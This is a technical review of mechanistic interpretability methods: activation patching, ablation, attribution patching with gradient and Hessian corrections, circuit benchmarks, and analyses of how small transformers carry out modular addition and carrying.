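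Large pretrained models have given much weaker results. In one example from Mueller and colleagues, a patch from 30+47 into 17+25 should remove the carry and change the answer from 42 to 32. They tried patching at the final token and at the end of the second number in each layer. Replacing the whole vector gave the predicted answer at most 35 percent of the time in Gemma-2 2B and 45 percent in Llama-3.1 8B. These low scores are unsurprising, because replacing the whole vector can also bring in the source's tens digits. Distributed alignment search avoids this by learning which directions within the vector to swap. It reached 65 percent in Llama but only 35 percent in Gemma, which they describe as chance level. They suggest that these models may have no such carry variable, or may store it in a nonlinear form.

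Dalton failed to change Olmo-3-7B's answers by swapping carries, and the attempt covered more than layer 27. Dalton first screened 31 layer boundaries on 16 problems, patching spans of one, two and eight tokens. To control for the disturbance of patching itself, Dalton compared the opposite-carry patch with a patch from the same problem. On the 64 test problems, the opposite-carry patch at layer 27 changed the log probability margin by only −0.006 and −0.016 in two versions of the model, slightly in the wrong direction. This is evidence against a carry concentrated in a few neighbouring tokens at one layer.

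### Removing an activation or adding noise

Ablation needs no second prompt. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts. Both remove everything the component contributes. If zeroing an MLP stops the model from adding, the MLP may have computed the carry, or it may only have helped the model predict that a digit comes next.

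Heimersheim and Nanda prefer swapping in activations from another prompt to using zeros or averages, because the choice of prompt determines what changes. Patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" traces information about the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt traces information about the language. Swapped activations also come from a real input, whereas zeros or averages may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

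Random noise can mislead in the same way. Meng and colleagues (2022) added noise to the starting vectors of each prompt's subject tokens, and located factual recall in the early-to-middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the subject with another, using 145 pairs of matched prompts. The noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was barely noticeable with swaps. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

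They found a likely reason in GPT-2 small. The prompts introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then mention John again as giving something away, so the right next word is "Mary". Attention heads called Name Movers copy the name to the output. On normal prompts, these heads give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. When noise is added to the repeated name, their average weights on the two names are 0.26 and 0.21, so the noise disrupts the mechanism under study as well as removing information.

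Later comparisons also favour swaps, though less strongly than the scores suggest. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits identified with swapped inputs did better than those identified with mean ablation or with a constant trained to harm the model's performance as little as possible. But they also scored the circuits with swapped inputs, which gave that method an advantage.

Ablation is still useful for broad questions about depth. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, suppressed attention's contribution from a chosen layer onward in a GPT-style model. Predictions generally changed less when the suppression began later, though this varied from token to token. This kind of experiment can show roughly when a token stops needing information from other positions, but it can't show which layer performs a particular step.

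### Restoring and corrupting

The patches so far copy clean activations into a corrupted run. This is called restoring, or denoising, and it tests whether an activation is enough to restore the clean answer. Corrupting, or noising, copies corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the clean answer depends on the activations they replace. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different experiments, and addition illustrates the difference.

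Suppose the clean problem is 43+38, the corrupted one is 41+36, and two heads each deliver one of the units digits. The carry needs both clean digits, like the output of an AND gate. Restoring either digit alone in the corrupted run gives 79 without a carry, so both heads look irrelevant, but corrupting either digit in the clean run also gives 79 and removes the carry, so both heads look important.

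With 49+39 as the clean problem and 41+31 as the corrupted one, the pattern reverses. Restoring either 9 brings the carry back, since 49+31 and 41+39 both equal 80. Corrupting only one 9 leaves the carry in place for the same reason. This is an OR gate, so only restoring detects the heads. The same two heads deliver the digits in both cases, so a researcher who ran one kind of patch on one kind of pair could easily miss them. Backup components can also keep corrupting patches from detecting a component, because they compensate when it is disrupted.

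A successful restoring patch also doesn't show that the component computed anything. Its saved output comes from the clean run, so it includes the results of earlier layers' computations. Restoring the activation at "=" after layer 5 would bring back the carry even if an MLP in layer 3 had computed it.

Removing a component and restoring it can have their largest effects at different layers. On the a·b + c task in TabPFN, ablating one attention head did the most damage at layer 0, while restoring that head from a clean run had the largest effect at layer 6.

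### Logit difference or probability

The choice of metric changes the size of an effect and sometimes whether it appears at all. If "8" and "7" are the only plausible tokens, the earlier logit differences of 4, −2 and 2.5 give "8" probabilities of 0.98, 0.12 and 0.92, and the normalised effect rises from 0.75 to 0.93. With accuracy as the metric it would be 1, because the patched model's top choice is "8". Probability levels off as the model becomes confident, and accuracy changes only when one answer overtakes another. Both can therefore exaggerate the effect of a component that happens to push one answer past the other.

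Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In GPT-2 small, head 11.10 lowers the score of the correct name. After the swap, the probability of that name was 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda's threshold for detecting a head was a change of about −0.027, and patching head 11.10 changed the probability by −0.022. They detected the head easily with logit difference, which they recommend as the default metric.

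Logit difference can also mislead, by making damage look like partial restoration. A patch that only broke the model might leave "8" and "7" with equal scores. The logit difference would then be 0, and the normalised effect would be (0 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.33, a third of a full restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers' scores separately. In a real restoration, the score for "8" rises, rather than just falling less than the score for "7".

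### From a layer to a block and a path

Swapping the residual stream at the "=" after layer 4 replaces everything written there so far. To narrow this down, the researcher swaps only the output of layer 4's attention block or only that of its MLP. If the attention output scores 0.70 and the MLP output 0.05, the difference arrived through attention. If the MLP output also scores high, the MLP might have computed the carry from what attention delivered. The researcher can't tell this from the attention patch alone, because the MLP recomputes its output from the patched input. Holding the MLP at its corrupted output during the attention patch removes the MLP's contribution to the score.

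When swapping a single block's activations has only a small effect, researchers sometimes swap those of several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda found that this usually gave a peak at least 20 percent higher than the sum of the separate effects of the same MLPs. In one experiment, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that sum for windows of three, five and ten layers. The layers may work together, or the window may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. In either case, the result applies to the whole window, so a peak centred on layer 15 doesn't single out layer 15. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

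Path patching tests one connection. An ordinary patch to component A affects everything after it. To test only the route from A to a later component B, the researcher changes A's contribution to B's input and nothing else:

h_B′ = h_B − o_A(corrupted) + o_A(clean)

Here h_B is the stream that B receives in the corrupted run and o_A is A's output. The researcher computes B's output from h_B′, inserts it into the corrupted run and measures the effect. Unlike an ordinary patch, this can distinguish a head that affects the answer only through B from one that also acts on the output directly.

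In practice, path patching comes last. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose worked examples teach a model to add one to every sum. It patches by token and by head for early hints, then moves to path patching. In the small arithmetic models of *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, patching individual connections helped show that the carry reaches the answer from positions at the end of the question, not from the "=".

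A newer method, Isolating Path Effects, follows whole routes from input to output one at a time, but this added precision has not yet given reliably better circuits. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) compared it with other methods on a score where 0 means the circuit behaves like the full model and random circuits get about 0.75. The method scored 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 small, but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5 and 0.54 on arithmetic in Llama-3.1.

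### Swapping two components at once

On the same score, Mueller and colleagues found that exact patching of single connections also reached 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 small but got 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. They used fewer examples for this slow method, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when several connections change together, whereas the early guides mostly treat exploration as a series of single swaps.

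Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out what single swaps can miss. Let a and b summarise the outputs of components A and B, where B receives A's output and, in the simplest case, b = ma + c. Let a_0 be A's value in the unpatched run. Now consider the term

(a − a_0)(b − ma − c)

Patching only B leaves a at a_0, so the first factor is zero. Patching only A makes B recompute to ma + c, so the second factor is zero. The mechanism could therefore include any multiple of this term without affecting a single-swap experiment. In 185 runs on real models (GPT-2 small and two Qwen models), single swaps never missed such an interaction completely, but in 171 of the runs its mean-square effect was more than ten times as large when both components changed.

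Their remedy is to measure four outputs. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference with A's output set to u and B's to v, and let 0 mean the value from the unpatched run. The four-point contrast is

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

If B has the same effect whether or not A has changed, T is zero. For the heads that deliver the digits, where the logit difference is −2 without the carry and 4 with it, T is 4 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 6 in the AND case and 4 − 4 − 4 − 2 = −6 in the OR case. When B receives A's output, an ordinary patch of A also changes B, so the researcher has to hold B fixed to measure Y(u, 0).

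Kadu and colleagues applied this to the Name Movers in GPT-2 small and the earlier heads that steer them away from the repeated name. In the median run, T was 2.62 percent of the Name Mover's typical effect, but the largest value within a run was typically 17.4 percent. In a preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts, T met both size limits in all eight sentence templates. The planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their effects were too close to numerical noise. Kadu and colleagues therefore call the result exploratory. The test fixed the Name Mover's output, so it doesn't cover how the earlier heads change what the Name Mover writes.

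Reusing an effect measured by a single swap looks reasonably safe for these heads. It is riskier for addition, because whether one digit produces a carry depends on the other, and heads that deliver the two digits should show a large contrast on many problems.

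## Estimating the effect of every component with gradients

Exact patching takes one run of the model for each component on each pair of prompts. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B and 100 pairs, that means about 100,000 runs, which is slow but possible. But the same model has almost 459,000 MLP neurons, and even the small Qwen2.5-0.5B has 179,749 connections between components, so patching each connection on 100 pairs would take about 18 million runs. Researchers therefore often estimate all the effects at once from gradients and save exact patching for the components that look important.

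### The first-order estimate

Let M(a) be the output score, such as logit(8) − logit(7), as a function of one component's activation a. Let δ be the change that a patch makes to a. Exact patching measures

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

If M were a straight line, its slope at a would be enough to work out Δ. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, treats M as if it were one:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

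The gradient ∇M(a) lists how fast the score changes with each entry of a. If the gradient is (0.5, −1) and the patch changes the activation by (4, −1), the estimated change in the score is 0.5 × 4 + (−1) × (−1) = 3.

This method is faster because backpropagation gives the gradients for every activation in one backward pass. The researcher runs both prompts, saves the activations, does one backward pass and multiplies each gradient by the difference between the two saved activations. The gradient plays the role that u_8 − u_7 plays in direct logit attribution, but it also covers effects that pass through later components.

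Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for connections. For a connection from component i to a later component j, it multiplies the change in i's output by the gradient at j's input, h_j:

Δ̂_ij = δ_i · ∂M/∂h_j

This gradient method approximates what path patching would measure. Zhang and Wang used one GPU to score all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small in 1.6 seconds, and those in Qwen2.5-0.5B in 5.9 seconds.

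### Where a straight line goes wrong

Suppose M(a) = a² and a patch changes a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at 1 is 2 and a changes by δ = 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect. The second-order term, half the second derivative times δ², is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4. Adding it gives 8, the true effect, because a² has no terms above second order.

The estimate also depends on the starting point. Patching from 3 back to 1 has a true effect of −8, but the slope at 3 is 6, so the estimate is −12. The slope at the midpoint is 4, which gives the right answer in both directions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that estimates from midpoint gradients also came close to the measured effect when a model's whole state was swapped at the readout.

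The two-neuron carry MLP from earlier is a harder case. The units digits sum to 7 in 41+36 and to 11 in 49+32. Changing the sum from 7 to 11 switches the carry on, but the output is flat around 7, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero. The second-order term is also zero, and starting from 11 gives the same result because the output is flat there too.

The estimate for the MLP's own output could still be accurate, because that output changes from 0 to 1 and the steps after it may be close to linear. Attribution patching could therefore find this MLP but miss the attention heads that bring it the digits. Most language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so their gradients would usually be small rather than exactly zero.

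### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by taking the gradient at several points between the two activations:

Δ̂ = δ · (average of ∇M(a + tδ) for t from 0 to 1)

For the carry, the slopes at four evenly spaced points (7.5, 8.5, 9.5 and 10.5) are 0, 0, 1 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.25, by the change of 4 gives the correct effect, 1.

With enough steps, this converges on the exact effect if only one component is varied at a time, but each component then needs its own series of runs. Ten steps for each head of Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task by Zhang and Wang's estimate. Exact patching of the same heads takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, so this version is of little use except for comparing methods.

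The version for circuits, EAP-IG, moves all the components together from one prompt's values to the other's and averages the gradients along the way. The compute it needs depends on the number of steps, not the number of components. But each connection's score also reflects everything else that changes along the path.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang asked where the error in attribution patching comes from and whether a researcher can predict it. They write it as

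Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of M and describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Their main claim is that the error comes mostly from the response of the later layers and not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network's response differed from that of the neuron's activation function by a factor of 2 to 66, with almost no correlation between them. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750 percent.

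This comparison probably overstates the claim for neurons. The local correction leaves out how strongly later layers respond to the neuron, so it was unlikely to work. In Pythia-410M, the median error was also 35 percent for patches to a neuron's input but only 4 percent for patches to its output, and only the neuron's activation function lies between the two. The claim is more convincing for attention heads, because the patch goes in after the head's nonlinear computation.

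The full Hessian is too large to compute, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. The researcher computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result. On Pythia-410M, this Hessian-vector product (HVP) raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. For large changes, a multi-step version splits the patch into K smaller ones and corrects each separately, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

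The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task with Mary and John, and "facts" is factual completion.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
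| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The five-step correction removes most of the error on names, except in Pythia-410M, where the activations change so much that a single step makes the estimate worse. It barely helps on facts. Integrated gradients and the multi-step correction should both approach the true effect as the steps get smaller, yet on Gemma-2-2B they agree closely with each other while both remain about 40 percent off. Adding steps may not fix this error.

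The correction takes little compute because it computes one product for all components together. That product also includes interactions between components, so it doesn't give each component's isolated effect. Computing a separate product for each component would isolate the effects, but it would take longer than patching each component exactly.

### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang also turn the second-order term into a reliability score:

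R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

R is the size of the correction relative to the estimate. In the a² example, R is 8 / (2 × 4) = 1, so the correction is as large as the estimate. When the estimate is zero, as in the carry example, the paper treats R as infinite. The score would therefore flag the carry, although the HVP correction couldn't repair its estimate.

The proposed workflow is to screen all components with attribution patching, then correct only those with a high R. For example, head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, which detects repeated tokens, has a true effect of 0.765 and ranks 7th among 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Its R was 1.32, above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

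On GPT-2's name task, correcting only the components with R above 0.1 gave 97 percent of the full improvement with 28 percent of the computation. With a threshold of 0.3, the workflow flagged 7 to 19 percent of components in three other models and cut the median error by only 10 to 30 percent. In Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were off by that much. A flag is therefore best treated as a reason to patch the component exactly, which takes one forward pass per prompt.

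Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many errors in the estimates for a given prompt have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of components and adds the median error to the estimate for every unpatched component. It uses the rest of its patching budget on the components with the largest estimates.

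With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had 17 to 26 percent less error than using the same time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. The sample used for the correction has to be representative, since shifting the estimates by the median error of the largest components made them worse in eight of nine settings. Both Guided-AP and checking only the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction matters mainly to a researcher who needs the sizes of the smaller effects. On subject–verb agreement, checking only the largest estimates also took less computation, and 32 exact patches per layer were enough to reduce the error to 1 percent.

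### Gradients that cancel inside attention

Because of how attention works, gradients and single exact patches can both miss an important component. A head applies a softmax to its attention scores, which makes the resulting weights sum to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Removing the first score moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output drops to 0 only when both scores are removed.

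The gradient vanishes for the same reason. If s_k is the weight on position k and g_k is the effect of that weight on the output, the gradient for score j is

s_j × Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

In the example, the first two positions have equal g and the third has zero weight, so every term is zero. This is the OR gate from the previous section, but within a single head. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they tested.

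Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways:

- **Softmax:** it recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature, which evens them out. At a temperature of 2, weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The third position then counts for more, and the gradients of the first two no longer nearly cancel.
- **Layer normalisation:** it treats the normalisation factor as a constant, so that removing one component doesn't appear to strengthen the others.
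- **Products:** it halves the gradient where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. If Q = 4X and K = 5X, then QK is 180 at X = 3 and 0 at X = 0, but the gradient at 3 predicts a drop of 360.

Halving is exact in that example only because X goes to zero. If X went from 3 to 1, the true drop would be 160, but the gradient estimate would be 240, and halving it would give 120. Edin and colleagues call the rule an oversimplification, since a component may contribute more to Q than to K.

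GIM is designed to estimate what happens when several interacting scores change together, so its estimates needn't match the effects of single patches. Zhang and Wang found its estimates for individual heads significantly worse than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. GIM may still be better for finding a whole circuit, where many components change at once.

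### How benchmarks rank the methods

MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, tests whether the connections that a method ranks highest can reproduce the model's behaviour without the rest. Let M(C) be the output score when every connection outside the circuit C carries activations from the other prompt. Then

faithfulness(C) = (M(C) − M(none)) / (M(all) − M(none))

MIB computes this for circuits of increasing size and summarises the resulting curve with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better and 0 is perfect. The shared-task scores in the previous section were CMD scores.

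CPR and CMD can conflict. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −2 with no circuit and 7 for some circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is 9/6 = 1.5, which raises CPR but counts as a distance of 0.5 in CMD. A circuit can exceed the full model's logit difference by leaving out components that lower it, such as head 11.10 in GPT-2 small. CMD is the more relevant score for understanding how the model computes its answer.

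These are CPR scores on MIB's public test set, where random circuits get about 0.25 to 0.28:

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Exact patching of connections | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.23 | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| HVP, five steps | 2.24 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

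The hybrid ensemble in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages three gradient-based methods with edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections to keep. Here, edge pruning starts from the EAP-IG scores. On the private test set, the ensemble had an average CPR of 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG alone, but CMD was 0.03 for both.

GIM's advantage is also mostly in CPR. Across 11 combinations of model and task, its CPR averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP, but its CMD was about the same as EAP-IG's. On arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, its CPR lead was small, at 1.09 to 0.99. The five-step HVP correction, computed separately for each connection, beat EAP and EAP-IG on both scores in five of six settings. This is better evidence of a closer match to the model than a lead in CPR alone, but computing each connection separately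 loses most of the speed.

Researchers can't use MIB to check whether a circuit is the true one, because nobody knows the true circuits of these models. For InterpBench, released in 2024, Rohan Gupta and others trained small transformers to carry out a chosen algorithm in chosen components, while preventing the other components from affecting the output. A researcher can then count how many of the right components a method finds. Success on these transformers may not carry over to ordinary models, whose training doesn't confine the computation to chosen components.

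All these methods need a contrast pair or some other source of replacement activations. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for gradient directions shared by paraphrases of the same task, and reports results comparable to or better than those of EAP-type methods on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Without a contrast, however, it would be hard to separate the carry from the rest of addition with such a method.

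### Choosing between exact patching and an estimate

Exact patching is the better choice when there is enough compute for it, and there usually is when the goal is to find the layer that handles a carry. In a 36-layer model, patching every attention block and MLP at three positions takes 216 runs per pair, or 10,800 for 50 pairs. Gradient estimates are also least reliable for large components. Zhang and Wang found median errors of about 45 percent for whole residual stream vectors in Pythia-410M and whole MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 4 to 7 percent for attention heads.

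Estimates become worthwhile for neurons and connections, because there are too many to patch one by one. The estimate should use the same replacement as the later exact test. *FlyHack* (2026) checked estimates against exhaustive tests in a model of the fly's visual system. It found that effect sizes were meaningful only for the intervention they were built for, whether that replaced activations with zeros, averages or activations from another input.

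After the screen, the researcher should run exact patches on the components with the largest estimates, those with a high reliability score, and a random sample of the rest. If the random sample reveals large effects that the gradients missed, the researcher can't safely use the screen to rule components out. Any component named in the final claim needs an exact patch, however large its estimate.

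## Showing that one MLP carries out an operation

An exact patch can show that an MLP affects the tens digit without showing what the MLP does. The MLP might compute the carry, move an already computed carry into a direction that later layers read, or only strengthen the carry's signal. To tell these apart, a researcher can compare probes on the MLP's input and output, patch the output alone, run the MLP by itself on constructed inputs, and then examine its neurons and weights. The later experiments take more work and rely on the earlier results, so it makes sense to do them in that order.

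### Probing and patching around the MLP

The researcher trains one probe on the residual stream just before the MLP and another on the residual stream just after the MLP's output is added. Comparing whole layers instead would mix the attention block's effect with the MLP's.

How much the comparison proves depends on the variable. For example, in addition modulo P, totals wrap round to 0 at P, as hours do on a clock. A linear probe can't find the right answer for every pair of operands while the MLP's input holds them separately. If a linear probe gets every pair right after the MLP, the MLP must have combined the operands nonlinearly.

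Showing which MLP computes a carry is harder because, as in the two-neuron example, the carry can be readable before that MLP has run. In that case, the other experiments are needed to identify the MLP.

For the output patch, suppose the model is adding 7 and 8 modulo 59, and the researcher replaces only the MLP's output with its output for 20 + 30. If the MLP supplies the sum, the answer should change from 15 to 50. Patching in the output for 20 + 54, which also gives 15, should leave the answer unchanged. Both results together would show that the output determines the answer through the sum and not through a single operand. An MLP that only passed on a sum computed earlier could produce the same results, so the researcher has to probe the input first.

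### A model that adds modulo 59

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small transformer on problems such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?", with all sums modulo 59. The model has to look up b and then add 17 and 19. It has two layers with one attention head each. The first layer has no MLP because the task turned out not to need one. The only MLP, with 512 neurons, is the last step before the unembedding.

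Attention looks up the operands' values. In layer 1, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so the vector at "17" gains the name b. The final "=" attends to the two operands and gains their names. In layer 2, the "=" attends to the plain number 19 and to the number whose stored name matches b, which brings in 17. At this point the model has fetched both numbers but has not added them.

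If this account is right, the MLP's input should point in the same direction as OV_2(17) + OV_2(19), where OV_2(n) is what the layer-2 head writes when it attends to the number n. Exoo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It was very close to 1, and much lower when they shuffled the operands. The MLP's inputs were also nearly the same for a sum of variables and the matching sum of plain numbers, so both kinds of problem use the same adding mechanism.

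Linear probes failed to predict the answer before the MLP and succeeded after it. No linear probe could have scored perfectly on an input of this form, so the failure before the MLP mainly confirms that no earlier component had combined the numbers.

Exoo and colleagues then cut the MLP out of the model and ran it on inputs they built themselves:

scores = W_U · MLP_2(OV_2(a) + OV_2(b))

The right answer had the highest score for all but two of the 3,481 pairs of numbers (99.94 percent). The formula contains no variable names, no token positions and no route around the MLP, so the addition doesn't need them. About 30 percent of the pairs never appeared in training in any form, so the MLP can't simply have memorised a table of answers.

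An isolated run like this shows that a route is enough to produce the answer, but not that the full model relies on it, because a larger network might have a second route. A second route is unlikely here, because the model has only one MLP and the real input to that MLP closely matches the constructed one.

The detailed analysis covers a single training run. In a second run, accuracy rose in the same stages, although the model was slow to handle a different variable. Exoo and colleagues report the same attention behaviour across initialisations. They expect the rest of the mechanism to carry over too, but don't show that it does.

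### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The network treats each number n as an angle wn, where w = 2πk/P and k is a whole number called the frequency. On an ordinary clock, P is 12 and a frequency of 1 gives 30 degrees per hour. To add 7 and 8, the method proceeds as follows:

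1. **Turn the numbers into angles.** The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of wa and wb, here 210 and 240 degrees.
2. **Add the angles.** The attention block and MLP together approximate the angle-addition formulas:
   - cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 7 and 8, these give 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, the cosine and sine of 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock.
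3. **Score every candidate answer c.** The output weights compute cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)). This is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.
4. **Add up the scores from several frequencies.** With only a frequency of 1, 2 and 4 o'clock score 0.87, only slightly below the 1 for 3 o'clock. Adding a frequency of 5, or 150 degrees per hour, raises the right answer's score to 2, while no other answer scores more than 1.

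Wrapping around takes no extra step because 450 degrees and 90 degrees are the same angle. Later work calls this method the Clock to distinguish it from a variant called the Pizza.

Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five frequencies. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, accounted for almost all of the map from MLP neurons to output scores. When they projected the neurons' activations onto these directions, they got multiples of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance. Removing the five frequencies reduced the model's performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it. The last result is particularly convincing because it rules out a large role for anything the explanation omits.

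### How neurons multiply

The angle-addition formulas multiply a term from a by a term from b, but a neuron's input only adds such terms, so the activation function has to produce the product. Squaring, for example, would do this, since (cos A + cos B)² contains 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A+B) + cos(A−B).

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, followed this through for networks with one hidden layer and no attention, trained to add modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights form a cosine wave with one frequency and some phase φ (the point at which the wave starts). Its output weights have the same frequency and the phase 2φ. With a squaring activation, the neuron's contribution to the score of answer c is proportional to

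cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc+2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c)+4φ)]

The first term in the square brackets is the score from step 3. The other two are noise that depends on φ, and they cancel when the neurons that share a frequency have evenly spread phases. The same cancellation occurs in *To grok or not to grok* (2023), which gives each operand its own phase. So no single neuron in the MLP can do the addition alone.

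The factor in front has no φ and doesn't cancel. Summed over all frequencies, it leaves two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, that are half as high as the correct one. So when such a network adds 7 and 8, the answers 14 and 16 get noticeably more support than the other wrong answers.

The trained networks used ReLU rather than squaring, so He and colleagues replaced ReLU with other functions after training to see which part of it mattered. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with x² or the absolute value of x, and fell to about 4 percent, roughly chance, with x or x³. ReLU is the average of x and its absolute value, and evidently only the absolute value contributes to the result. The swap takes almost no computation, and it tests a claim about the mechanism that probes can't test.

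Exoo and colleagues compared their MLP with weights that *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) had derived mathematically. They plotted the input to neuron 70 for every pair of operands, and it closely matched the predicted sum of two cosine waves with a frequency of 11. This is weaker evidence than the projections and removals of Nanda and colleagues. The input to any neuron in this MLP has to be a function of *a* plus a function of *b*, so only the cosine shape is informative. The plot also shows only the neuron's input. The isolated run shows that the MLP adds correctly, but not that it uses this method.

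A neuron can also look random because the researcher plotted it against the wrong quantity. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the same angle method in a transformer that multiplies. When each number is written as a power of a fixed base, multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. A neuron that forms a clean wave when plotted against the exponents looks irregular when plotted against the numbers themselves.

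### Where the products appear

The difference between single-operand terms and products also helps distinguish what the MLP computes from what attention computes. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) looked for both in an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and draws their sum. Single-operand terms appeared in the self-attention, and products appeared in the feed-forward block (the MLP), but before its activation function. In a standard MLP, everything at that point is a linear map of the MLP's input, apart from any normalisation, so products there would suggest that an earlier component had made them. Measurements before and after the activation function show whether the MLP made the products.

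In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) took such readings in a model that solves chains of equations modulo 23 by running the same two layers repeatedly. They ran it on all 23³ combinations of values for three variables and broke the activations down by frequency. A function of the variables' sum requires terms with the same frequency for all three variables, and these terms grew steadily from the MLP's hidden layer before activation to its output. As in *Assign and Add*, the first attention layer copies the names of the variables, the second fetches their values, and the last MLP adds them.

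Altabaa and colleagues used this division of labour to sort the model's errors. Of 40 errors on about 23,000 test problems, they assigned nine to the first attention layer, one to the second and 30 to the MLP. They assigned an error to the MLP whenever both attention steps had worked, so those 30 would also include any errors with causes they hadn't thought to check for.

### Carrying in two-layer models

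Column addition has several nonlinear steps that depend on one another, unlike modular addition, which has only one. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer models on sums of three-digit numbers and found that different parts of the model perform different steps. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates totals below 10 from those of 10 or more. Attention in the second layer determines which columns receive a carry, and the final MLP adds one to those columns.

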